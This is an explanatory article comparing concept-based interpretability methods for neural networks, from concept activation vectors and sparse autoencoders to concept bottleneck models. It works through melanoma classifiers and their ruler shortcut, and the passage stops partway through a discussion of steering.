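# Comparing concept-based explanation methods for neural networks by the tasks they support

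## What concept-based explanations are

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network does in terms that people use. For example, a dermatologist checks a mole for signs such as irregular streaks or a bluish-white veil. A concept-based explanation of a classifier for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, reports how much the classifier's output depends on those signs. Older explanations of image classifiers mostly refer to pixels or single units inside the network, and leave the reader to work out what these mean.

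### Networks, layers and activations

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations. For an image classifier, the input x is a list of the image's pixel values. The first layer multiplies these values by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, and so on, until the last layer produces a score for each possible answer. An algorithm sets the weights during training. It runs the network over thousands of images that people have labelled and shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. A trained classifier is the network with its weights fixed after training.

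A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for one input, and each position in the list is a neuron. Concept-based methods usually split the network at one layer. The part up to the split, g, turns the input x into an activation, and the part after it, f, turns that activation into an output, so the whole network is f(g(x)). *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) uses this kind of split to describe quite different methods.

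Cutting the network into g and f separates two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the network represents streaks, meaning that g produces systematically different activations for images with streaks than for images without them. The second is whether the network uses streaks, meaning that the output of f changes when that part of the activation changes. A network can represent streaks without using them, because information can be present in an activation without affecting anything later in the network.

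The analyst chooses which layer of the network to examine, and this choice affects which concepts they can find. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of an image network. The classifiers could detect colours at almost any layer, but they recognised objects and people better in the later layers.

### What a heatmap shows and what it leaves out

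According to *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025), the most common explanation of an image classifier is the heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the image to show how much each pixel or region contributed to the prediction. One simple way to make a heatmap is to take the derivative of the output score with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a popular method in radiology, traces the derivatives back only to the last layer that keeps the image's spatial layout, so its maps are coarser.

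A heatmap can be informative when it highlights the wrong part of an image. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), a review for radiologists, describes chest X-ray models for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that relied on the chest drains doctors insert to treat it. A heatmap that highlights the drain should therefore raise concern about the model.

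A heatmap can highlight the right part of an image without showing what about that part affected the prediction. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three faces that a network sorted into age groups. All three heatmaps highlight the area around the eyes. Analysing the network's internal units linked the youngest prediction to large irises and round eyes, and the oldest to heavy wrinkles around the eyes and on the eyelids. In another example, the heatmap for a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, highlighted the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether colour or shape mattered. When the researchers separated the contributions of individual concepts, the largest came from a dotted texture found on the bird's torso.

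*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) illustrates the point with two heatmaps of a photograph of a dog. One shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same, but anyone who saw only the first would probably find it convincing.

Kim and colleagues tested whether people can read heatmaps correctly. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was right. To find out whether a network relied more on the picture or the caption, they measured its accuracy with the captions removed. Then 50 online workers looked at heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. Workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, when chance was 50%,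 and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The test should have suited heatmaps, because the caption had its own part of the picture and the question was only about where the evidence was.

That early experiment tested two kinds of heatmap, but more recent findings are not much better. Durak and colleagues report a mammography benchmark that checked whether the brightest point of a heatmap fell inside the lesion an expert had marked. Three methods from the Grad-CAM family scored 0.41, 0.30 and 0.35 out of 1. A low score could mean that the heatmap misrepresents what the network used or that the network relied on tissue outside the lesion, and the heatmap alone cannot show which.

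### Concepts and three ways to reach them

Kim and colleagues describe explaining a network as a translation problem. The network's state is a point in a space whose axes are pixel values and neuron activations, while people think in a space with axes like "striped" or "curly". An interpretation is a function from the first space to the second, and it need not be perfect. Some of what the network computes may have no human name, and no list of concepts will include every idea a person might ask about.

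A concept is a property with a human meaning that a network may represent and use. The literature often uses the term more loosely. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) also counts clusters of similar images, typical pieces of training images and phrases from written descriptions as concepts. This looser usage has a drawback, because a cluster of images means nothing to a clinician until somebody has looked at it and decided what its members share.

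There are three main families of methods.

- Some methods take concepts that a person supplies through examples. The person collects images with streaks and images without, and the method looks for the difference between the two sets in the activations.
- Other methods discover concepts in the activations. An algorithm finds patterns that recur across many images, and a person inspects each pattern and tries to name it.
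- Others build the concepts into the model. The best-known design, the concept bottleneck model, predicts named concepts first and computes its final answer from them.

Most methods that use examples or discover concepts are post-hoc, meaning they explain a network that has already been trained. Built-in methods require a different network. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for built-in interpretability. An explanation that matched a black box everywhere would be the black box itself, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user cannot know where. Kim and colleagues raise a practical objection: a new model may be costly for people who already have one that performs well. Durak and colleagues take a position roughly in between. They argue that post-hoc methods are needed to audit the many black-box tools now deployed in radiology, but that there is a strong case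 for preferring a built-in model when it performs comparably.

Rudin's argument is good, but it gives concept bottleneck models less of an advantage than it might seem, because they are still deep networks up to the point where they predict their concepts. A reader can follow how f predicts "melanoma" from "streaks" without knowing how g predicted "streaks". Poeta and colleagues call these models inherently transparent only "to some extent", which seems right.

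A method can belong to more than one family. The model in *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) both discovers its concepts and has them built in. It correctly classified one photograph of a melanoma with a score of 99.7%, and its explanation consists of three concepts, each with a box drawn on the image, an importance score and similar patches for comparison. The top concept, with an importance of 0.35, lies at the centre of the lesion on an atypical pigment network, a mesh whose lines vary in colour, thickness and spacing. A dermatologist can agree or disagree with that, which is hard to do with a bright area on a heatmap.

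### A melanoma classifier with a shortcut

Skin lesions make a convenient test case because dermatologists have written down what they look for. The 7-point checklist scores seven structures visible in a dermoscopic image (a magnified photograph of the skin), including streaks and the blue-whitish veil. According to *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020), irregular streaks are a clue for melanoma, while regular ones indicate a benign lesion. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used the checklist to audit melanoma classifiers.

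This example uses an invented classifier small enough to work through by hand. For one photograph, g produces three concept values between 0 and 1. The concept "streaks" means irregular streaks. Then f multiplies each value by a weight and adds the products to a fixed bias of −2.

| Concept | Value in this photograph | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaks | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Blue veil | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
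| Ruler | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The products sum to 2.9, and adding the bias of −2 gives 0.9. This total is the logit, the classifier's raw score for melanoma, which can be any number, positive or negative. The classifier converts a logit z into a probability between 0 and 1 by computing 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives 0.71 for z = 0.9. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and higher logits mean melanoma is more likely than not.

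Researchers often prefer to measure concepts' effects in logits, because the effects add up there but not in probabilities. The same change in logit can look large or negligible when measured as a probability, depending on the starting logit. For example, raising the logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 3 to 4 raises the probability only from 0.95 to 0.98.

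The ruler should not be in the table. It is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no valid link to it. Attia and Mukherjee (2026) explain in *CAMEO* that doctors use the ruler to record a lesion's size, mostly when the lesion looks suspicious, so rulers appear more often next to melanomas. A classifier can use this pattern to score well on photographs from the same clinics. But it has learned to detect a clinician's earlier suspicion, which is of little use to another clinician who wants a second opinion on the skin.

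Rulers appear often enough in some image collections for a classifier to learn from them. *DermArtifactDB* (Gómez-Martínez, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) reports ruler markings in 20.3% of 19,000 images from ISIC-2019, a widely used public collection, but in none of the 200 images in a smaller collection from a Portuguese hospital. Testing a classifier on the Portuguese images would therefore not show how it reacts to a ruler.

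*Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) tested a melanoma network already approved for the market on photographs of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas. Each photograph was tested without a scale bar and with digitally added bars in six designs, with nothing else changed. Without a bar, the network's specificity, the share of harmless moles it correctly cleared, was 87.9%. Four of the six designs reduced it to between 0% and 43.9%. Detection of melanomas did not change significantly, so an evaluation that counted only missed cancers would not have revealed the problem.

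One network can contain both valid concepts and shortcuts, as in the invented example. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) examines a melanoma model in which some components match blue-white veil and irregular streaks, and one neuron matches a measurement scale bar. The model uses the scale-bar neuron slightly more for melanoma than for other diagnoses. Two further shortcuts, reddish skin and blue plasters, count strongly towards "other", which is arguably more dangerous because they could cause a classifier to miss a cancer.

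### Attribution, debugging and control

People want different things from such an explanation. Attribution means measuring how much each concept contributes to a prediction. An auditor needs it to judge whether the classifier relies on streaks or on rulers. Debugging means finding and then repairing a model's reliance on something it should not use, and is mainly the developer's job. Control means deliberately changing the output by changing a concept inside the model. For example, a clinician who sees no streaks in the photograph might want to correct the 0.9 before accepting the 0.71. Developers also want control, for example to enforce a safety requirement across all inputs.

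An early medical trial by Kim and colleagues suggests that a method can be good at one of these tasks without being good at the others. They examined a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 to level 4, and measured how sensitive its predictions were to the signs doctors use. Its predictions of level 1, the mild form, were sensitive to aneurysms, which are diagnostic of a higher level. This fit a known fault, since the network often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight at level 1. The method had given her an attribution and a plausible lead on a bug, but no way to make that change, because it leaves the network unmodified.

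## How concepts are found in a network or built into it

Kim and colleagues had to find how aneurysms were represented in the retinopathy network's activations before they could measure how sensitive the network was to them. Each of the three families of methods has its own way of finding a concept in a network or building it in.

### From examples

Kim and colleagues start with two sets of images: one that shows the concept and one of random images. For some concepts they used only 30 images from a search engine. Both sets go through g, so each image becomes a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A linear classifier then looks for a flat boundary with the concept images on one side and the random images on the other. It chooses a list of weights v and a bias b so that, for as many activations a as possible,

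v·a + b > 0 if the image shows the concept, and v·a + b < 0 if it does not.

The dot product v·a multiplies the matching entries of v and a and adds the results. The vector v, called the concept activation vector (CAV), is normal (at right angles) to the boundary and points towards the concept's side, so v·a rises as an activation moves that way. In a layer with two neurons and v = (0.6, 0.8), an image with activation (3, 1) scores 2.6 and one with activation (1, 0) scores 0.6.

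This procedure returns a vector even when the concept images have nothing in common. In a space with n axes, a flat boundary can separate almost any n + 1 points, however they are divided into two sets, and layers often have hundreds or thousands of neurons. Perfect separation of 60 images is therefore no evidence that the network represents the concept. To address this, Kim and colleagues retrained each CAV, typically 500 times, against different random images and kept only the concepts whose importance scores stayed consistent.

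Even a consistent CAV may represent something other than its label. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, perhaps because chief executives wear suits. What a CAV represents also depends on the comparison images. If an analyst compares streaky moles with random photographs, the classifier may mostly learn to recognise skin. One remedy is a relative CAV, which separates a concept from similar ones, such as stripes from dots and meshes.

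There may also be no flat boundary between examples that have a concept and examples that don't. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) gives the example of a network that tells tigers, lions, cows and zebras apart. Its last layer has to separate the four animals, but training doesn't require it to put the two striped ones on the same side of a flat boundary. If tigers and zebras occupy opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows in the other two, no straight line separates the striped animals from the plain ones.

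Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They use a kernel, a function that gives a high value for two activations that lie close together and a low value for two that lie far apart. The concept's density at an activation a is then

ρ(a) = average closeness of a to the examples with the concept − average closeness of a to the examples without it.

Where ρ is positive, the concept's examples dominate. The method fits a support vector classifier, which draws a curved boundary and keeps only the examples that determine it, so each new activation need not be compared with every example. With 200 examples in each set, the curved boundaries classified unseen images better than CAVs did in networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. The advantage was largest in the deepest layers, which had fewer neurons, making it harder for a flat boundary to separate the two sets.

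Regions make it harder to test what happens when an activation contains slightly more of a concept, because no single direction leads into a region from every starting point. A flat boundary is also sometimes enough to identify a concept. In a network that predicted deaths from prostate cancer, Crabbé and van der Schaar looked for the five grades that doctors use to describe how likely the cancer is to spread. Using a linear kernel, which gives a flat boundary, they identified the grades with 90% to 100% accuracy.

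### From words

For some networks, the analyst can replace the example images with a word. CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained on captioned images to map each image and its caption to nearby points in a shared space. The text encoder's output for "stripes" can therefore serve as a concept vector w. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives the usual score for an image with activation a as the length of a times the cosine of the angle between a and w.

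This takes much less effort than collecting images, but it works directly only if the network under study is CLIP's own image encoder. CLIP must also have learned the concept. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found CLIP less reliable for specialised concepts such as the blue-whitish veil. For skin lesions, they instead trained each CAV on 50 pairs of labelled images.

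### By discovery

Defining a concept with examples or words requires someone to think of it first. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) proposed ACE in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, a method that needs only a trained classifier and some images of one class. They used 50 images per class from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

1. It cuts each image into pieces at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 pieces, to capture whole objects, parts and textures.
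2. It enlarges each piece to the size the network expects and records its activation at one layer.
3. It groups the activations with k-means clustering. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. It discards pieces that lie far from their group's centre.

ACE produces groups of image patches, ranked by the importance score from Kim and colleagues, but does not name the groups. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six patches, and they were right 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants agreed much less on what to call the groups. When they described a group in one word, on average 56% of them chose the most common word or a synonym of it.

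Discovery can reveal concepts that an analyst would not have thought to test. For the class "basketball", the most important group showed the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) criticised ACE for allowing each piece to belong to only one group, and for filling the space around a piece with a uniform colour that the network may react to. Its method, also called CRAFT, uses rectangular crops, which many networks have already seen in training. It takes the crops from every image the network assigned to the class, including misclassified ones, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. In one example, a network classified an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. CRAFT traced this to two concepts that the researchers named "dirt" and "ski pants".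 The network presumably associated ski pants with shovels because people shovelling snow often wear them.

CRAFT finds its concepts by non-negative matrix factorisation. It stacks the activations of all the crops into a table A, with one row per crop and one column per neuron, and looks for two smaller tables U and V that minimise

‖A − UV‖², with no negative numbers in U or V.

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between A and the product UV. Each row of V is a concept's direction, and each row of U lists how much of each concept a crop contains. The method assumes that the activations are never negative, which holds for any layer that replaces negative sums with zero.

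In a small invented example, the layer has three neurons and V has two rows, v₁ = (1, 0, 2) for "dirt" and v₂ = (0, 1, 1) for "trousers". A crop with activation (2, 1, 5) is exactly 2v₁ + 1v₂, so its row in U is (2, 1). Because the amounts cannot be negative, one concept cannot cancel part of another, which tends to produce concepts that look like parts of a whole. For a new image, CRAFT keeps V fixed and solves for the non-negative amounts that best rebuild the image's activation.

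If a person can't make sense of a concept, CRAFT can split it. It takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and factorises their activations at an earlier layer. Deep layers tend to merge features that indicate the same class, but an earlier layer may still represent them separately.

### Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that ACE's clustering and CRAFT's factorisation solve the same problem, dictionary learning, under different restrictions. Dictionary learning means finding a list of directions V (the dictionary) and amounts U so that UV comes as close as possible to A.

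K-means fits this description if each row of U must contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The product UV then replaces each activation with one row of V, and the best row is the nearest cluster centre. In the invented example, this restriction would reduce the crop (2, 1, 5) to v₁ alone, with a squared error of 11, whereas CRAFT's mixture had no error. CRAFT allows more than one concept per crop and requires only that U and V contain no negative numbers.

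The 2023 comparison measured how much each restriction hurts performance. The results below are for ResNet-50, a common image network, averaged over ten ImageNet classes. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older statistical method that requires the directions to be at right angles, is included as a reference.

| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Share of amounts that are zero | Instability across subsets of the data (lower is better) |
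|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means, as in ACE | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Non-negative factorisation, as in CRAFT | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Factorisation reconstructs almost as well as PCA and finds much more stable concepts, so it is a sensible compromise. But PCA has the lowest reconstruction error possible for any set of directions of the same size, and even its error is large. Most of the error therefore comes from using so few concepts, and much of what the layer computes lies outside all of them.

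A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows many more concepts but only a few at a time. It is a small second network with an encoder, which turns an activation a into a list of feature values h, and a decoder, which turns h back into an approximation â of the activation. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, use the standard form:

h = ReLU(W_E(a − b) + b_E)

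â = W_D h + b

W_E and W_D are tables of weights, b and b_E are biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average over the training images of

‖a − â‖² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_m).

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The term with λ is a penalty that grows with the feature values, so the encoder leaves a feature at zero unless using it improves the reconstruction enough. In the invented example, using both concepts gives a penalty of 3λ, while dropping v₂ gives a penalty of 2λ plus a squared error of 2. Using both gives the lower total when λ is below 2. A higher λ therefore gives shorter descriptions and worse reconstructions. Some newer SAEs omit the penalty and keep only the k largest feature values, setting the rest to zero.

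The columns of W_D serve as the dictionary, and h corresponds to a row of U. An SAE differs from CRAFT in the size of its dictionary and in how it computes the amounts. It usually has more features than the layer has neurons, because many researchers think networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 65,536 features on a layer of CLIP, 64 for each neuron. Once trained, the encoder computes the amounts for a new image in a single pass, while CRAFT has to solve a small optimisation problem for each image.

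Many of the features are useless because they never or almost never activate. De Santis and colleagues removed these by running the original network on reconstructed activations and deleting the features that activated least often, as long as the network's predictions barely changed.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) points out that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. Small changes to the sparsity, the dictionary's size or the random starting weights can produce quite different features with a similar error. A low reconstruction error therefore does not mean that the features are the right ones. Before reporting that an SAE found streaks in a melanoma classifier, researchers should probably train the SAE more than once.

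Even a large SAE can miss concepts that the user cares about. Kulkarni and colleagues used an automatic tool to label each of their SAE's 65,536 features with the best match from a list of concepts. The labels covered 1,153 of 1,197 concepts from a list of simple visual ones, but only 3,445 of 4,729 and 4,333 of 7,827 from two lists drawn up for ImageNet, the dataset on which they had trained the SAE. Some of the missing concepts may be present under another label, since each feature gets only one. To fill the gaps, they propose a hybrid method that deletes the least useful features and trains additional ones to match concepts that the user names.

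### Concept bottleneck models

The methods described so far leave the network unchanged and rely on it having already learned the concept. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead trained the network to learn the concepts. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) still has the form f(g(x)), but g has one output for each named concept, and f takes only those outputs as input. Turning an ordinary network into a CBM requires only resizing one layer to the number of concepts and training it to match concept labels. The drawback is that every training image needs a value for each concept c as well as its correct answer y.

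Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts.

- Independent training fits g to the concept labels and f to the correct answers, with the true concept labels as f's input. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- Sequential training fits g first and then trains f on g's predictions. If g is often wrong about blue veils, f can learn to give them less weight.
- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts.

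Joint training approaches sequential training when λ is very large, and produces an ordinary network when λ is near zero, with a middle layer that has the right number of outputs but need not represent the concepts. At values in between, the diagnosis influences g, so the model's version of "streaks" can drift towards whatever helps to predict melanoma, which is one source of leakage.

Whether early CBMs matched the accuracy of standard networks depended on the task. On a dataset of 36,369 knee X-rays, joint and sequential CBMs using ten clinical concepts graded arthritis with a typical error of 0.418 grades, slightly better than a standard network's 0.441. When identifying 200 bird species, a standard network was wrong 17.5% of the time, while the joint CBM using 112 attributes was wrong 19.9% of the time and the sequential one 24.3%. The bird attributes are also less informative than they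 look, because Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings, even when its wings are not visible in the photograph.

The same experiments give a reason to be cautious about CAVs. Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the bird attributes from the standard network's activations. These classifiers had an error of 9.3%, compared with about 3% for the CBMs. A network not trained on a concept may not represent it in a form that a linear classifier can detect.

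### What g passes on for each concept

For each concept, g can output a soft or a hard value. A soft value is a probability, such as the 0.9 for streaks in the invented melanoma classifier. A hard value is that probability rounded to 0 or 1. With hard values, the classifier's inputs would be 1 for streaks, 0 for blue veil and 1 for the ruler, which would raise the logit from 0.9 to 1.0 and the probability of melanoma from 0.71 to 0.73. The difference is small here, but rounding also turns 0.6 into 1, which hides the uncertainty. Soft values preserve it, but they also allow the leakage that rounding would mostly remove.

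A single number per concept can be too little when the list of concepts is incomplete. One solution is to add some unnamed values to the bottleneck, but f can then rely on those instead. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, enlarged the named concepts. For each concept, their network produces two vectors from the image, c⁺ for when the concept is present and c⁻ for when it is absent. It also estimates the probability p that the concept is present. What f receives is the mixture

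c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.

If p is 0.1 but an expert can see that the concept is there, the expert can set p to 1, and the model then passes on only c⁺. The training objective is similar to that of joint CBMs, with one term for the answer and one for the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that these models are at least as accurate as standard networks. But their explanations are harder to read. In the invented classifier, "streaks" has one value and one weight, whereas a concept embedding model represents it with a vector. The model can pass on different vectors for two images with the same p for streaks, so p alone no longer determines what the concept contributes.

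### Bottlenecks from existing networks

Few medical image collections have a label for every concept on every image. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoided the problem by building the bottleneck from a network that somebody has already trained. They take a set of concept vectors, either CAVs or CLIP's text vectors, and compute a value for each concept i from the network's last activation a:

value of concept i = (a·vᵢ) / (vᵢ·vᵢ).

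Then they train a new f on these values, with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero. They call the result a post-hoc CBM. The name can mislead, because the method keeps g but replaces f, so the new model's predictions can differ from the original network's. Explaining a post-hoc CBM therefore does not explain the original network.

How much performance drops after the replacement depends on the concepts. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used eight dermatological concepts to separate malignant from benign lesions, and measured how often the model scores a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. The share fell from 0.963 to 0.947 on one collection and from 0.821 to 0.736 on another. The second drop is considerable, although they describe both results as matching the original model. Adding a correction that f computes from the whole activation raised the second figure to 0.801,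 but the explanation is then less complete because the correction isn't tied to any concept.

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) generated a list of concepts with GPT-3, an early large language model, instead of writing one by hand. They asked it for the most important features of each class, the things people commonly see around it and the broader categories it belongs to. Then they deleted entries that were too long, too similar to a class name or to another entry, or absent from the training images.

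The method also works for networks other than CLIP. CLIP scores every training image for every remaining concept, and a new layer on top of the existing network learns to reproduce the pattern of those scores. The measure of agreement cubes the standardised scores before comparing them, so the images that show a concept most strongly count most. The method drops any concept that the layer cannot learn well enough. A final layer with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class then makes the prediction. On ImageNet, with 4,505 concepts, the model was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the original network.

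A language model that has never seen the images can suggest concepts that no image could show. De Santis and colleagues found entries like "warm to the touch" and "medical report" in concept lists generated this way for skin lesions.

### Bottlenecks from a network's own features

The newest CBMs take their concepts from an SAE, so the list starts with features the network has learned. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), the SAE runs on CLIP's image activations, and a multimodal language model names each feature from the images that activate it most. A language model then scores the names and removes those that are hard to see, do not help tell the classes apart, or describe a shortcut such as the background. The shortcut filter could help in a skin classifier, where it might remove "ruler" from the new model's list, but it would leave the underlying network unchanged.

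De Santis and colleagues apply the same idea to networks other than CLIP. They show GPT-4.1 ten images that activate a feature and ten that do not, and ask what the feature responds to. They treat the answer as a guess, so they have GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 images for the presence of the named concept and train a new concept layer on those labels, instead of using the feature itself as the bottleneck. The value for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" is therefore learned from images that GPT-4.1 judged to contain such nests. For skin lesions, though, GPT-4.1 supplied both the names and the labels, and no dermatologist's labels were used to check them.

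The comparison used explanations of equal length, because a concept bottleneck model (CBM) with enough concepts can reach high accuracy through leakage alone. In each model, an average of five concepts had to account for 95% of the contributions to a class's score.

| Accuracy with about five concepts per decision | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
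| CBM from SAE features | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Label-free CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |

The label-free CBM's accuracy on ImageNet is much lower here than the 72.0% Oikarinen and colleagues reported, mainly because it now uses far fewer concepts to explain its predictions. The SAE-based model does better, but still loses over six percentage points on skin lesions, the task where a wrong answer matters most. Naming and labelling its concepts is also fairly cheap, at about $0.16 each, or roughly $12 for the 73 skin concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet ones.

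These hybrids suggest that the families are similar despite their separate histories. Rocchi and colleagues show that a typical CBM, like CRAFT and SAEs, chooses a set of directions in a layer and gives each image a non-negative amount of each. The activations that can be built by adding up such amounts form a cone. An SAE can therefore be tested by checking whether a few of its features, added together, come close to the directions that a CBM learned from human labels. But unlike CRAFT and SAEs, a CBM is trained to predict concepts and answers and isn't trained to reconstruct the activation. An SAE can therefore pass the test and still contain thousands of features that no CBM could help to check.

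The methods differ most in what they require from the user. In the table, "labels" means concept labels. Every CBM also needs the correct answers for its training images.

| Method | Labels needed | Access to the model needed | Original model kept? | Who names the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAV or concept activation region | Images with and without each concept | Activations at one layer | Yes | The analyst, beforehand |
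| Text vector | None | Activations of a vision-language model's image encoder | Yes | The analyst, beforehand |
| ACE | None | Activations at one layer | Yes | A person who inspects the patches |
| CRAFT | None | Predictions and non-negative activations | Yes | A person who inspects the crops |
| SAE | None | Activations for a large set of images | Yes | A person or a language model, afterwards |
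| CBM or concept embedding model | Every concept on the training images | Full control of training | No | Experts, before training |
| Post-hoc CBM | Images with and without each concept, or none with CLIP | Activations at the last layer | g only | The analyst or an existing list |
| Label-free CBM | None | Activations at the last layer | g only | A language model, from the class names |
| CBM from SAE features (De Santis and colleagues) | None from people; a language model labels up to 1,000 images per concept | Activations at the last layer | g only | A language model, from the images |

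## What it means for a method to support a task

Comparing methods by the tasks they support is harder than comparing them by what they require from the user, because a tick in a table of supported tasks can mean different things. If CRAFT gets a tick for debugging, that might mean only that a developer could use its output to look for faults. It might instead mean that someone has found a fault that way, as with the astronaut classified as a shovel because of the "ski pants" concept, or that developers find more faults with CRAFT than with the alternatives.

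Showing that a method worked once does not show that it works best. Nicolson (2024) gives an example in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, an Oxford doctoral thesis. The researchers who introduced Grad-CAM trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and the heatmaps revealed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. They then added male nurses and female doctors to the training images. Grad-CAM had helped them find a real bias. But 93% of the nurses in the original images were women and 78% of the doctors were men, and Nicolson notes that a quick look at the dataset would have revealed the same problem.

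To show that a method beats the alternatives, a study has to include them, even the simple ones. Nicolson describes a study in which five anaesthetists did better at a task about preventing low blood oxygen when they had a model's predictions and explanations than when they worked without the model. No group saw the predictions without the explanations, so the explanations may not have contributed to the improvement.

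### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program computes a score that stands in for the quality of the explanation | The reconstruction errors of ACE and CRAFT |
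| Human-grounded | Often lay people | A simplified task | Online workers judging from heatmaps whether a network relied on the picture or the caption |
| Application-grounded | Experts in the field | The real task or part of it | Doctors diagnosing patients with a particular disease |

In a human-grounded test, people might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. These tests are cheaper than studies with experts and make it easier to control how hard the task is. For application-grounded tests, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing how much an explanation helps with how much one written by another person would help, which is a demanding baseline.

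They consider functionally grounded scores most suitable when experiments with people have already validated the kind of explanation being scored. Without that validation, a better score may make no difference to users. A review that Nicolson cites found that only one in five papers introducing a new interpretability method tests it with users. One in three offers only anecdotal evidence, such as a few explanations that look reasonable, which falls below the lowest level in the table.

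A high level of evaluation does not guarantee a fair comparison. The study with anaesthetists involved real experts but left out an important alternative. An automated evaluation can compare twenty methods, but on a score that doesn't matter to any user. A tick that means "better for this task" requires a study that involves the relevant users and compares the method with the relevant alternatives.

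Doshi-Velez and Kim also proposed a table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in each cell. One cell might record how well a small decision tree helped doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. With enough cells filled, an algorithm could estimate the rest, much as a film service predicts ratings for films a customer hasn't seen, but each filled cell requires its own study in a real application. They also suggested what might make two tasks similar, including whether the user needs general patterns or the reasons for one decision, and the user's available time and expertise. By those criteria, a developer who spends a week looking for shortcuts in a model and a doctor at a bedside have different needs, even if both read the same list of concepts.

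### Why success at one task does not carry over

Researchers can often control a model by steering, which means adding a vector to an activation and letting the rest of the network run on. It is tempting to conclude that the model normally uses that direction, but it may not. Consider another invented melanoma classifier, whose last layer has two neurons. The first responds to streaks. The second has an activation of 0 for every photograph of skin. The classifier computes

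logit = 2a₁ + 3a₂ − 2.

A photograph with a₁ = 0.9 gets a logit of −0.2, or a melanoma probability of 0.45. Adding 1 to the second neuron raises the logit to 2.8 and the probability to 0.94. Steering works very well here, even though the second neuron has never contributed to a real prediction. Its weight of 3 could be left over from its random starting value, because training changes a weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies, and that activation was always 0. Relying on derivatives would also be misleading, because the logit's derivative is 3 for the unused neuron and only 2 for streaks.

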